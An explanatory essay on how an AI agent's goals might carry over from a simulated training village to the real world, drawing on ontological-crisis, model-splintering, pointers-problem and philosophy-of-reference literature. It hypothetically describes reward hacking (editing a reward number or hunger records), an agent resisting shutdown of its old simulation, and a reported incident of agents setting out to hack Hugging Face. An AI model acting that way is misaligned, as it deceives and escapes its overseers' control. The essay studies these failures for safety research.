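# Would attitudes learned in a simulation carry over to the real world? Ontological shift in AI agents

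## An agent trained in a simulation meets a larger world

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers often train agents in simulated worlds before using them in the real one, because simulated accidents harm nobody and a computer can simulate a lot of practice quickly. Training gives an agent skills, but also habits of pursuing some things, protecting others and ignoring the rest. These habits form around whatever the simulated world contains. AI safety researchers ask whether they would carry over to the real world, and in what form.

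Suppose a company trains a caretaker agent in a simulated village with 100 villagers, fields, a granary and weather. Each villager has a hunger level that rises through the day and falls when the villager eats. The agent scores well when hunger stays low, and after long practice nobody in the village goes hungry. The company then connects the same agent to cameras, delivery vans and a bank account in the real world, which holds about eight billion people. None of them has a hunger level that the agent can read. They buy food in shops, cook for one another and sometimes skip meals on purpose. The granary is gone, and so are the 100 villagers, unless they still exist as data on a computer the company owns.

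Several actions would now be faithful to the training in some sense. The agent might look after the first 100 people it meets, or try to feed everyone. It might find nothing around it that counts as a villager, and so do nothing. It might try to keep the old computer running. We can't use the scores from the village to decide between these, because the agent never had to choose between them there.

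### The terms

The caretaker learned by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes a cycle in which the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and then observes the next state and a reward, a single number that indicates how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts this policy to earn more reward. Some methods, which the textbook calls model-based, use a model of the environment to improve the policy, while model-free methods search for a good policy directly, without one.

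A world model is the agent's internal account of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict what its actions will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, includes in the world model a transition rule, $T(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability that the world will be in state $z_{t+1}$ at the next step if it is in state $z_t$ now and the agent takes action $a_t$. For the caretaker, $z_t$ might record all 100 hunger levels and the number of sacks in the granary. If $a_t$ is "give a sack of grain to villager 12", then $T$ should put a high probability on states in which villager 12 is less hungry and the granary holds one sack fewer. The rule may not match how the world actually behaves. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a pizza drone with a mislabelled map, whose world model is wrong about the streets below it.

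A world model can also be accurate and leave most things out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. The caretaker's model leaves out money and vitamins, which is sensible inside the village because its task there doesn't depend on them.

An ontology is the set of kinds of things, states and relations in terms of which an agent models its world. The caretaker's ontology contains villagers, sacks, fields and hunger levels. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how much the agent prefers it. A simple one for the caretaker would be

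$U(z)$ = the number of villagers in state $z$ whose hunger level is below 20,

which runs from 0 to 100. The formula depends on the ontology. Without villagers or hunger levels it has nothing to count.

Reinforcement learning, however, does not normally write such a formula into the agent. Reward shapes the policy during training, and the policy is what remains afterwards. The broader word "attitude" is therefore useful. It means a lasting disposition to seek, avoid, protect or ignore something, whether or not the agent stores it as an explicit goal. Attributing attitudes to a program is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, the practice of describing a system by its goals and beliefs because this helps to predict what it will do. *Math for AI safety* observes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to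 do. According to the paper, mathematicians still need to work towards definitions of "goal" and "belief" that are precise enough for someone to measure them in an AI system.

A model-free caretaker may still have an ontology to lose, because it may have learned a world model without being designed to. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that this happens to any agent that accepts many different goals, such as steering the environment into a given state, and comes within a fixed margin of the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of them. Such an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, because its policy encodes all the information needed to simulate that environment. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never picks its actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability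 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and whose choices involve some chance. It also shows that the result holds for less general agents, since the model can be recovered from their policies for goals that combine just two subgoals.

These theorems apply to agents that are good at many tasks. An agent with one task might need only a few reflexes, and this could be true of a caretaker that only learned to carry grain towards red hunger bars. Even if the policy contains a model of the villagers, the agent's attitudes may be about the red bars instead. But the more capable and general the caretaker is, the safer it is to assume that it has some kind of ontology, which it could outgrow.

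### Three changes at once

When the caretaker leaves its village, its inputs become unfamiliar, its concepts no longer fit what it encounters, and it may come to believe that the village was a simulation. Each of these can happen without the other two.

Unfamiliar inputs alone are a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it later meets. Suppose the company moves the caretaker to a second simulated village with different faces, a wetter climate and a granary painted blue. The agent may fail to recognise the granary or plant too late. But there are still 100 villagers with hunger levels, so its utility function still applies, and it has learned nothing new about what kind of place a village is. Similarly, a self-driving car trained on American roads may well crash in Britain, but its concepts of roads and pedestrians still apply there.

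The standard example of an agent's concepts changing while the world stays the same is the diamond maximizer in *ontology identification*, a reference article on AI alignment. Its programmers know atomic physics but no deeper physics. They define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they build an agent whose world model represents each carbon atom as a basic object with the type number 6. The utility function counts type-6 objects with four type-6 neighbours. Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Its new, better model has no basic carbon atoms, only nuclei with six protons and the electrons they share, so there are no type-6 objects for the utility function to count, although the diamonds themselves have not changed.

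This is an ontological shift, in which the agent replaces its ontology with one it finds more accurate. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, calls the shift an ontological crisis when it leaves the agent's goal without a definite meaning. People have such crises too. The encyclopedia-style entry *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that the motives and goals based on that faith no longer make sense.

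An agent's ontology could shift without any new inputs, although the diamond maximizer arguably received some when it saw the results of a physics experiment. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. The agent could do this by thinking alone, and its utility function would still be defined in terms of the old representation.

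The remaining change concerns the agent's reality belief, its belief about whether its present surroundings are real or simulated. Suppose the company leaves the caretaker where it is and tells it, truthfully, that the village runs on a computer. Suppose also that the villagers play simulated games on their own computers, so the agent already has the concept of a simulation. Its inputs will be like those it had before, its transition rule will predict them as well as ever, and $U$ will still be as well defined. The only change is that the agent now places the village in a category it already had. (A caretaker without the concept of a simulation would have to acquire it, and so would also go through an ontological shift.) The definitions don't determine whether the agent will continue to care about the villagers to the same degree.

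Of the three changes, unfamiliar inputs mainly threaten the agent's competence, and a change of ontology threatens the meaning of its goal. A new reality belief can change what the agent does even if its competence and the meaning of its goal stay intact. An agent that leaves a simulation need not go through all three changes. The caretaker could keep its old ontology in the real world and still sort everything it sees into villagers, sacks and fields, with poor results. It could also never learn that it had been in a simulation, or mistake the real world for another simulated village.

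### One problem or several

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has suggested that ontological crises and bad behaviour outside the training environment are fundamentally the same problem. In both, the agent extrapolates imperfectly from partial data. He explains this in an AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), using the term "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts on which someone built a goal break down. Asked whether this covers ordinary novelty as well as new physics, he describes a continuum from questions with obvious answers, such as whether a car in a new colour is still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it can be quite unclear what to do.

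In Armstrong's formalism, a world model is a set of features together with a probability distribution over their values. The features of a gas might be pressure, volume and temperature, which the ideal gas law relates. A change of model is a translation from one set of features to another, such as from pressure and temperature to atoms that bounce around. We can then carry the probabilities across and compare them. If they agree exactly, the new model is a pure refinement of the old. If they disagree, as they will when the gas contains several kinds of atom, the agent has also found an error in its earlier beliefs. Armstrong said the formalism was general enough to produce toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails, but he did not know whether it would be useful except as an aid to thinking.

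In his example of the failure, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". Its reward depends on the label, and expression and text always agree. Once the AI can change the text, some pictures show unsmiling people marked "happy". The old reward no longer has one clear meaning, and it hardly matters whether the world changed or the agent's understanding of it did. The caretaker faces the same problem, because "has eaten", "has a low hunger level" and "is healthy" went together every day in the village. In a real city, one can be true without the others, and the agent has to extend its attitude to one or another of them.

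Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, raised an awkward consequence of the continuum view. The Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, reaches a new record length almost every day. Strictly speaking, the world is therefore always new, and one could extend any concept in the usual way or reverse it when the next block is added. Armstrong accepted that splintering happens constantly. He replied that one should ignore reversals for which there is no evidence, as people do with similar puzzles in science, and that human judgment is clear about which novelties are irrelevant. That seems right for people, but an agent that has just left its simulated village has no such judgment unless its training supplied it. On the continuum view, much of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding which differences matter.

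Another reply accepts that the two failures are alike but denies that they have the same cure. Suppose the caretaker keeps a record of village scenes, each labelled "fed" or "hungry". After a change of ontology, it can search the record for whatever in the new description picks out the same scenes. The diamond maximizer could do this with a tray of old diamonds, since it can re-examine them and find that nearly all are arrangements of six-proton nuclei in the new model. On this view, the regularity that the agent relied on still exists but has a different make-up than the agent had assumed. Behaviour outside the training environment, however, can reflect a real limit on extrapolation, which rereading old records won't remove. If the village contained no infants, the record has no information about how to feed them, and the caretaker needs more data.

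An argument in *implications of automated ontology identification* shows that the first half of this reply is too hopeful as it stands. Suppose two settings, A and B, share every labelled easy case but have different correct answers for some new case $x$. An agent that has only the labels cannot tell which setting it is in. If it must be safe in both, it has to answer "no" to $x$, which will be wrong in one of them. In the caretaker example, the trainers wanted those 100 individuals fed in setting A, and whoever was hungry fed in setting B. Every record from the village is the same in both settings, and $x$ is the question of whether to feed a hungry stranger.

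A change of ontology can leave several new concepts that fit the old examples, even for familiar objects. Armstrong thinks there was really only one way to carry inertial mass over into relativity. But the old idea of temperature, he told AXRP, has two successors, one in the physicist's definition and another in the science of how heat feels to people. A record of hot and cold days would give little basis for choosing between them. Retained examples can therefore settle an ontological crisis when only one candidate fits them, but when several fit, the agent again faces the problem of partial data, as Armstrong's suggestion implies.

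The kind of extra data matters too. Armstrong describes a small classification task in which each image shows one digit above another. Two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the curves and strokes offer hundreds, any of which would be enough for the task. If the system then sees many unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it has reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features. If it sees images that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the halves become the relevant features instead. Such unlabelled experience narrows what the trainers might have meant to a short list, but the agent needs more labels, or someone to ask, to learn which item they had in mind. The real world would give the caretaker plenty of unlabelled experience, but labels only if people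 provided them.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, divides the subject further. It treats keeping a goal's effect constant through a change of ontology as many problems, which differ in difficulty and need different methods. One broad class concerns granularity, the fineness of detail in a model. When the caretaker learns that people are made of cells, the granularity changes, but it can still find a villager-sized object at the coarser level. Learning about money is a different kind of change, because the caretaker's old ontology had no place for money at any level of detail. This division is compatible with Armstrong's single description, which is a fair account of what goes wrong, but it is more useful to someone who has to fix the problem.

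What happens to the caretaker's attitude depends largely on what the attitude was about: the villagers, their hunger levels, the agent's own reward, or only its percepts, which are what its sensors deliver at one moment. If it was about villagers, the agent needs a way to translate it into an ontology that has people in it, and there may be more than one. The agent might also have an entirely different attitude after the shift. There are arguments about all of these questions, and now some observations from experiments on trained agents and from the incidents of 2026. According to *Math for AI safety*, in one of those incidents, in July, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the AI platform Hugging Face.

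## What an attitude learned in a simulation is about

Many things in the simulation changed together. When villager 12 ate, a bar in the agent's visual feed turned from red to green, the agent received a reward, and a number changed in the memory of the company's computer. The caretaker's attitude could be about any of these. The table lists five candidates and, for each, what the agent would count when nobody in the village is hungry.

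| The attitude is about | What the agent counts |
|---|---|
| Percepts or reward | 100 green bars in its visual feed, or a high reward number |
| These particular villagers | Villagers 1 to 100, all fed |
| Data structures | 100 records in the computer's memory with a hunger value below 20 |
| Anything in the villagers' role | 100 things that get hungry and eat, all fed |
| People as such | 100 people, all fed |

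A data structure is an organised set of values in a computer's memory. Villager 12 might be a record with fields for a name, a position and a hunger level.

### Same conduct in the village, different conduct outside

Each candidate corresponds to a utility function, and in the village all five functions give the same number. If 93 villagers are fed, then 93 bars are green, 93 records hold a hunger value below 20, and so on. An agent that maximizes expected utility scores each action by averaging the utilities of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. If two utility functions assign the same value to every state the agent can bring about, they also give the same averages, and the agent chooses the same action under either one. A caretaker with any of these attitudes will therefore give the same sack of grain to the same villager at the same time of day.

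This holds only while the agent cannot change one candidate without changing the others, for example by repainting a bar or editing the computer's memory. An agent that cares about people must also believe the villagers are people, whether or not they are.

Suppose the company connects the caretaker to the real world and leaves the village running on the old computer. If the caretaker cares about reward, it will do whatever raises its reward number. It will feed real people if the company rewards it for that, at least until it finds an easier way to get reward. If it cares about green bars, it may look for a screen that shows some. If there are neither bars nor reward, it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

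A caretaker attached to the 100 villagers themselves will want to keep the old computer running. Real people will matter to the caretaker mainly because they supply electricity and spare parts.

An agent whose attitude is about the data structures behaves similarly at first, because the villagers depend on the records. But it could now put the records in perfect order by opening the file and writing a zero in every hunger field, or by stopping the program when all 100 values are low. An agent attached to the villagers would probably resist stopping the program, because the villagers would no longer eat or do anything else.

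If the attitude is about whatever plays the villagers' role, what it applies to in the real world depends largely on how much of that role the agent has learned. If the agent has learned only that a villager has a need that grows through the day and shrinks when someone supplies it, the attitude applies to people, but also to cattle and perhaps phones. If the role also includes talking, living in a house and working in a field, the attitude no longer applies to cattle or phones, but it also excludes most people who live in cities.

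The company presumably hoped the caretaker would learn an attitude to people as such. With that attitude, the caretaker would try to feed hungry people in the real world, but it would have no guidance about people who skip meals on purpose, because no villager ever did. It would keep caring about the villagers only if it still thought of them as people.

### The underdetermination argument

Evidence underdetermines a question when it is compatible with more than one answer. The argument that training underdetermines the caretaker's attitude runs as follows.

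1. Training changes the agent only in response to what happens during training.
2. During training, all five candidates recommend the same action in every situation and earn the same reward for it.
3. Training therefore cannot favour one of them by rewarding it more than the others.
4. In the real world, the candidates recommend different actions.
5. So the agent's record in training does not tell us what it will do in the real world.

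The conclusion applies to the training record, not to the trained agent, which will respond in some definite way when it meets a hungry stranger. Reward alone won't have determined that response. The design of the agent's network, the random values the network started with and the order in which the agent met the villagers may all have affected it.

Developers can weaken the argument by training the agent in situations where the candidates would lead to different behavior. They could break some of the hunger bars, so that a villager goes hungry behind a green bar, and reward the agent for feeding him anyway. They could replace the villagers every week, so that an agent attached to particular ones would earn less reward. But no such scheme can rule out all but one candidate. A simulation can't show whether the agent cares about people or only about simulated people, because everyone it meets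 there is simulated. And if every correction comes as reward, an agent that cares only about reward will pass every test.

More observation of the agent's choices may not help either. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related point about people in *The Pointers Problem*. Someone can care about the happiness of people they will never meet or affect, and none of their choices will reveal it. To see why, write a utility function as

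$U = f(X) + g(Y)$,

where $X$ stands for the things the agent's actions can influence and $Y$ for those they can't. When the agent compares two actions, the expected value of $g(Y)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Agents with completely different versions of $g$ therefore behave alike. For the caretaker in its village, $Y$ includes everyone outside, and $g$ could express concern for them, indifference or even hostility. Once the company gives it delivery vans, these people move from $Y$ to $X$. A part of the utility function that had never affected its behaviour, and that training had no opportunity to correct, then begins to guide it.

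### Simpler and more natural concepts

A common reply is that learning systems tend to settle on simple hypotheses among those that fit the data. This is a good reason to dismiss contrived candidates, such as a goal that reverses when the next Bitcoin block is added. It is less useful for choosing among the five candidates in the table, which are all fairly simple.

Which of them is simplest depends on the language we describe them in. In English, "people" is a single word. In the code that runs the village, the shortest description probably names the hunger field of each record. For an agent that reacts directly to images, a patch of green may be simpler than either. A preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong concept. This may have happened in the CoinRun experiment, where an agent trained to reach a coin at the end of each level learned to run to the end instead.

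A more ambitious version of the reply appeals to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Filan (2022) explored in the interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes this as the hypothesis that basic features of the world lead almost all kinds of mind to the same ontologies. Wentworth's example in *The Pointers Problem* is the concept of a tree, which picks out a pattern that occurs in many places. Examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different world model would have reason to notice the pattern. If this applies to people too, an agent that needs to predict the real world should eventually form a concept of a person much like ours.

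*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives reasons to doubt that an AI would learn human concepts. There may be many ways to divide up reality, and a learner's needs and design may influence which it adopts. Some concepts may also be more useful than ours, and a very capable agent would have reason to look for them. The essay still predicts that concepts of everyday things, such as dogs and tables, will stay fairly stable as agents improve. The concept of a dog has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, even though physics has changed enormously. But this prediction assumes that the agent has already learned to pick out the same things as the human concept, so it doesn't show that the caretaker in its village learned the human concept of a person.

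The village may have been a poor place to learn the concept of a person, because its inhabitants have no organs, parents or opinions. The most useful pattern to learn there is that a villager's hunger level rises and a meal lowers it. An agent that built its concept of a villager around this pattern would have learned its surroundings well, but the concept might then resemble that of a pawn in chess, the essay's example of a specialized concept. Calling a piece of wood a pawn means adopting rules under which any piece of wood could be treated as one, and nobody would invent the concept without the game. If "villager" is a concept of this kind, it came from the scoring rules, and the caretaker would not count anyone in a city as a villager unless it kept playing the same game there.

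The reply has a gap even if the simulation is rich and the hypothesis is true. The agent would have a natural concept of people, but it would also have concepts of hunger bars, computers and its own reward, all of which help it to predict things. The hypothesis is about which concepts an agent is likely to have, so we can't use it to work out which of them the agent's attitude will attach to.

### Goals defined over percepts

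A designer who writes the goal by hand might choose percepts on purpose, because this avoids an ontological crisis. As de Blanc explains, the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when an agent changes its ontology. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which always tries to maximize the values in its reward channel. Over $n$ steps, we can write such a goal as

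$U(p_1, \ldots, p_n) = r_1 + r_2 + \ldots + r_n$,

where $r_t$ is the reward that the agent receives as part of its percept $p_t$. There are no villagers or atoms in this formula. A caretaker with this goal could come to think of the villagers as people, as molecules or as code, and it would still know what a reward of 7 was.

De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent care about what it does to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. He would rather put what they care about into the utility function than into an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. Inside the village, the caretaker could get reward only by feeding villagers. In the real world, it might discover that the reward comes from a computer in an office, and that changing a number on that computer is easier than delivering food. It could do this while knowing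 that people were hungry.

*The Pointers Problem* describes a similar failure when the percepts belong to a human judge. An AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. They rank worlds low when they see mass graves on the news, but don't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* concludes more generally that an AI that relies only on such feedback will optimize people's estimates of their values.

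Percept-based goals can also lose their meaning when an agent moves to a new body. De Blanc assumes that an agent's possible sensor signals are fixed and leaves the replacement of sensors to further work. The caretaker used to receive a feed from the village software and now receives images from cameras. If its goal was about green bars at certain positions in the old feed, that goal has no definite meaning for camera images. A goal about the reward number carries over only if the company keeps the same reward channel.

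### The pointers problem

The alternative is a goal about things beyond the percepts. To examine it, Wentworth models a person as an agent with a world model made up of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid do(A=a)]$,

the utility it expects if it takes that action. Most of the variables in $X$ are latent, which means that the agent infers their values and does not observe them directly. A person's eyes receive light, from which the person infers trees, cars and other people. The utility function $u$ takes these inferred variables as its inputs.

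Wentworth imagines someone who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they were. What should an AI do for this person if there are no ghosts? Reassuring them wouldn't satisfy the preference, because it isn't about their beliefs. But it doesn't correspond to anything in the world either, and makes sense only within a model that contains ghosts.

The pointers problem is to work out which things in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to an agent's latent variables, and what it means for them to correspond. Wentworth thinks some variables, such as those for trees, correspond to something and others do not. An AI trying to help a person may predict the world badly if it adopts the person's model, but a better model may lack the inputs to the person's utility function. De Blanc's ontological crisis has the same form, except that a single agent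 has both models, one before the shift and one after.

The caretaker, too, could have attitudes to things that don't exist. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) describes a simulation that covers only the subject's local surroundings and extends them when the subject moves. The village software might similarly save computation by not simulating villager 12 while he is indoors. The caretaker's model would still contain a villager 12 who sleeps in his bed, because this helps predict that he will come out hungry in the morning, but nothing in the computer would correspond to the sleeping man. The caretaker's attitude to his breakfast may therefore have a real object while its attitude to his sleep has none, and the caretaker would have no reason to suspect a difference.

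### What the word "person" refers to

If the caretaker learned the word "person" from simulated people, does the word apply to real ones? Philosophers have debated a closely related question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* describes the sceptical worry that prompted the debate: if I don't know that I am not a brain in a vat, I don't seem to know anything else about the world around me. Hilary Putnam replied in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that such a brain's words would not mean what we suppose.

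Putnam considers a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. He argues that a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has the right sort of causal connection with it. The brain has no such connection with vats like the one that contains it, so its word "vat" refers to vats in the world it perceives, or perhaps to the computer processes that produce them. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it means a vat of that kind, and the thought is false because it isn't in one.

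The argument is related to Putnam's earlier story of Twin Earth, where the lakes hold a liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Oscar, who lives on Earth, uses "water" to refer to H₂O, while his twin uses it to refer to XYZ, even if neither knows any chemistry. If the caretaker's word "person" works the same way, it refers to the simulated villagers, and the caretaker's attitude to persons is, strictly speaking, about things on the old computer. The caretaker would then be mistaken whenever it called a passer-by a person, as Twin Oscar would be if he landed on Earth and called our rain water.

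Putnam's argument assumes that the brain has always been in the vat. An agent that had read a lot of human writing before entering the village would be causally linked to real people through that writing. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also raises the possibility that an agent acquires a human language's ontology by learning the language. We would have much more reason to credit such a caretaker with our concept of a person than one that had known only the village.

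Chalmers agrees with Putnam that beings in a lifelong simulation can have mostly true beliefs, but he doesn't rest this on a causal theory of reference. He points out that words can fail to refer despite having plenty of causal connections to the world. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things released, but no such substance exists. Someone might think that "villager" also fails to refer.

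His own argument starts from a discovery that we could make about our world. Suppose we learned that beings outside our universe had created it, and that computation underlies its physics. We would conclude that tables consist of bits, just as we concluded from quantum mechanics that they have a surprising microscopic nature. We would not conclude that there are no tables. Chalmers argues that someone who learned that they had always lived in a simulation would be learning much the same thing, together with a fact about where their mind is, and should react in the same way. In *The Virtual and the Real* (2018), he calls the resulting position virtual digitalism: virtual objects are real digital objects. Its rival, virtual fictionalism, treats them as fictions. On Chalmers's view, the caretaker was right to believe in villager 12, and its attitude to him still has an object while the village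 is running. (How much a digital object matters is another question.)

*Virtual Realism* (2019) argues that Chalmers's position, if it is sound, should also apply to the objects in scientific computer simulations. A weather forecaster's computer might then contain real digital storms. Chalmers's 2003 essay has a possible answer. It requires the simulation to be connected in the right way to someone's experiences, and without that connection, he writes, it is "simply a simulation". This requirement would exclude the storms, but it might also exclude the village, since nobody knows whether an agent like the caretaker has experiences.

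In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), Chalmers replies to another objection, from the philosopher Terry Horgan. Horgan holds that we are directly acquainted with spatial properties, and that a brain in a vat is wrong to attribute them to the things around it. Chalmers answers that physics has already shown that space is unlike the space we experience, yet Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. In his view, space is whatever plays the role of space, and digital properties could play that role in a simulation.

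This appeal to roles shows that one of the five candidates, "whatever plays the villagers' role", is ambiguous. For Chalmers, the role identifies the thing, but something else that played the same role in a different possible world need not be the same kind of thing. If "person" works like this, it refers to whatever played the role of a person in the village, and people in a real city do not qualify merely by playing that role there. By contrast, anything that plays the role of a pawn is a pawn. The agent's attitude could therefore keep it devoted to the old computer or lead it to feed the people in the city, depending on which reading is right.

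"Person" may work differently again, because Chalmers doesn't think all words work like "water". In the film *The Matrix*, Neo's real body is bald, but on Chalmers's account he is right to believe that he has hair, because his word "hair" refers to virtual hair. But Chalmers calls words such as "friend", "philosopher" and "action" semantically neutral, because they mean the same inside a simulation and outside it. "Person" is not among his examples, but it seems to belong with "friend" and "philosopher". If it does, then real passers-by are persons in the caretaker's sense of the word. The villagers were persons only if they had minds. If they were simple programs, the caretaker was wrong throughout its training to think that it was feeding people.

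But a caretaker may not be able to form a neutral concept of a person from hunger bars. Chalmers suggests that such concepts draw on an understanding of basic notions, including experience, belief and cause. A caretaker in a village of simple programs might learn about causes but nothing about minds. It could then use our word "person" to mean something closer to "thing that eats".

What an agent's thoughts are about also depends on its history. Chalmers considers someone who lived an ordinary life until yesterday, when scientists plugged him into a simulation of Las Vegas. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because his thoughts are still about the world where he has spent most of his life. The caretaker moves from a simulation to the real world, so its first thoughts in the city would presumably still be about the village. As it dealt with more real people, its thoughts would probably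 come to be about the real world, though it is hard to say exactly when.

An agent may act on a resemblance even when its words don't strictly apply, so we can't predict its behavior from a theory of reference alone. Chalmers distinguishes two aspects of meaning. Oscar's and Twin Oscar's thoughts about water share an internal aspect, which is roughly about watery-looking stuff, but differ in another aspect, which is about H₂O for Oscar and XYZ for Twin Oscar. A caretaker that doesn't know it has moved will probably act on the internal aspect and feed anything that looks enough like a villager. Once it learns what the villagers consisted of, it may have to choose between the two aspects. If Twin Oscar came to Earth because he was thirsty, he could learn that the water there is H₂O and still drink it, as long as it quenched his thirst. But if he came to collect more of the liquid from his lakes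 at home, he would leave without taking any.

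## Translating a preference into a new ontology

Suppose we know what the caretaker's attitude is about. It wants the villagers fed, and its utility function $U$ counts how many of them are. The caretaker still has to apply $U$ in a world it now describes in other terms. If its new ontology contains shoppers, restaurants and bank balances, it needs a way to work out the utility of a given arrangement of these.

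De Blanc proposed a procedure for designers who write a utility function by hand for an ontology they understand. Before they switch the agent on, they want a program to translate that function into all the other ontologies the agent might adopt. An agent that nobody designed to translate its goals may behave quite differently. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, but he made every step explicit, so we can see exactly where a translation goes wrong.

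### De Blanc's method

The method applies to finite state models. Such a model has a finite set of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each time step, the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "move left". The world then enters a new state, with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the motor symbol. Finally, the agent receives a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

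We can write the whole model as tables of probabilities. Each motor symbol $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$, whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $j$ to state $i$ when the agent does $x$. A sensor matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor symbol (row) in each state (column). Every column in each matrix adds up to 1.

The agent starts with a utility function $U$ over the states of an old ontology, $O_0$. It then comes to believe that a new ontology, $O_1$, is more accurate. De Blanc looks for a map from the new states to the old ones, $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$. The map goes in this direction because the agent needs to evaluate new states. Given a new state, it can use $\phi$ to find the corresponding old state, then look up that state's utility. The translated utility function is therefore the composition $U \circ \phi$.

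The map $\phi$ is stochastic, so it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. We can write it as a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new one, where each column adds up to 1. If $\phi$ matches a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to an old state worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 7.

Many such maps exist. De Blanc sets out three requirements for a good one:

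- The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, and the labels on their states should make no difference.
- If the two models are isomorphic, which means that they are identical apart from their labels, the map should be an isomorphism. It should match each state with its exact counterpart.
- If the two models are nearly isomorphic, the map should nearly be an isomorphism.

He justifies the near-isomorphism requirement by pointing out that both ontologies model the same reality. Each should resemble that reality, so they should resemble each other.

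To find the map that is most like an isomorphism, he adds a map in the opposite direction, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. For the old model to simulate the new one, $\phi$ translates a new state into the old ontology, the old model predicts the effect of action $x$, and $\phi^{-1}$ translates the result back. In matrix form, these steps are $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$, read from right to left, and the product should be close to the new model's own prediction, $T_1^x$. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$. The same should hold when the new model simulates the old one.

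De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_i P_i \log (P_i / Q_i)$,

which is a standard measure of how badly a distribution $Q$ approximates a distribution $P$. It is zero when the two are the same, and infinite when $Q$ rules out something that has a positive probability under $P$. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The program then looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total:

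$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x \| \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D_{KL}(A_1 \| A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x \| \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D_{KL}(A_0 \| A_1 \phi^{-1})$.

The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra factor in each of these terms, so the matrix dimensions don't match and the matrices can't be multiplied.

One early commenter on de Blanc's paper asked why he had chosen this divergence, which gives a different answer if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped. Another thought the search for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature" because so many hard philosophical problems stand in the way. De Blanc would probably have accepted part of this criticism, since he wrote that he wanted to open the subject rather than close it.

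### The corridor

His one worked example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to be at the right end, so the four squares have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. In the matrix for moving right, $T_0^R$, the column for square 2 has a 1 in the third row and zeros elsewhere, because the move leads to square 3. The columns for squares 3 and 4 both have their 1 in the fourth row, because moving right from square 3 leads to square 4 and an agent already at square 4 stays there. The sensor matrix $A_0$ has a row for each of the three readings. Its columns for squares 2 and 3 are identical because both squares give the reading "neither end".

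The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for $\phi$ by hill-climbing, starting from random values and repeatedly making small changes that improved the score. This can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a better map exists, and the program found several. The best of 10 runs gave the following map. Each column shows how one new square divides among the old ones.

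| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end squares of the new corridor match the end squares of the old one, and the squares next to the ends match their old counterparts. The new middle square has no single counterpart, so it is split almost evenly between old squares 2 and 3. The translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc considers this the most intuitive answer. He allows that someone might conceivably want the agent to stop one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent had thought.

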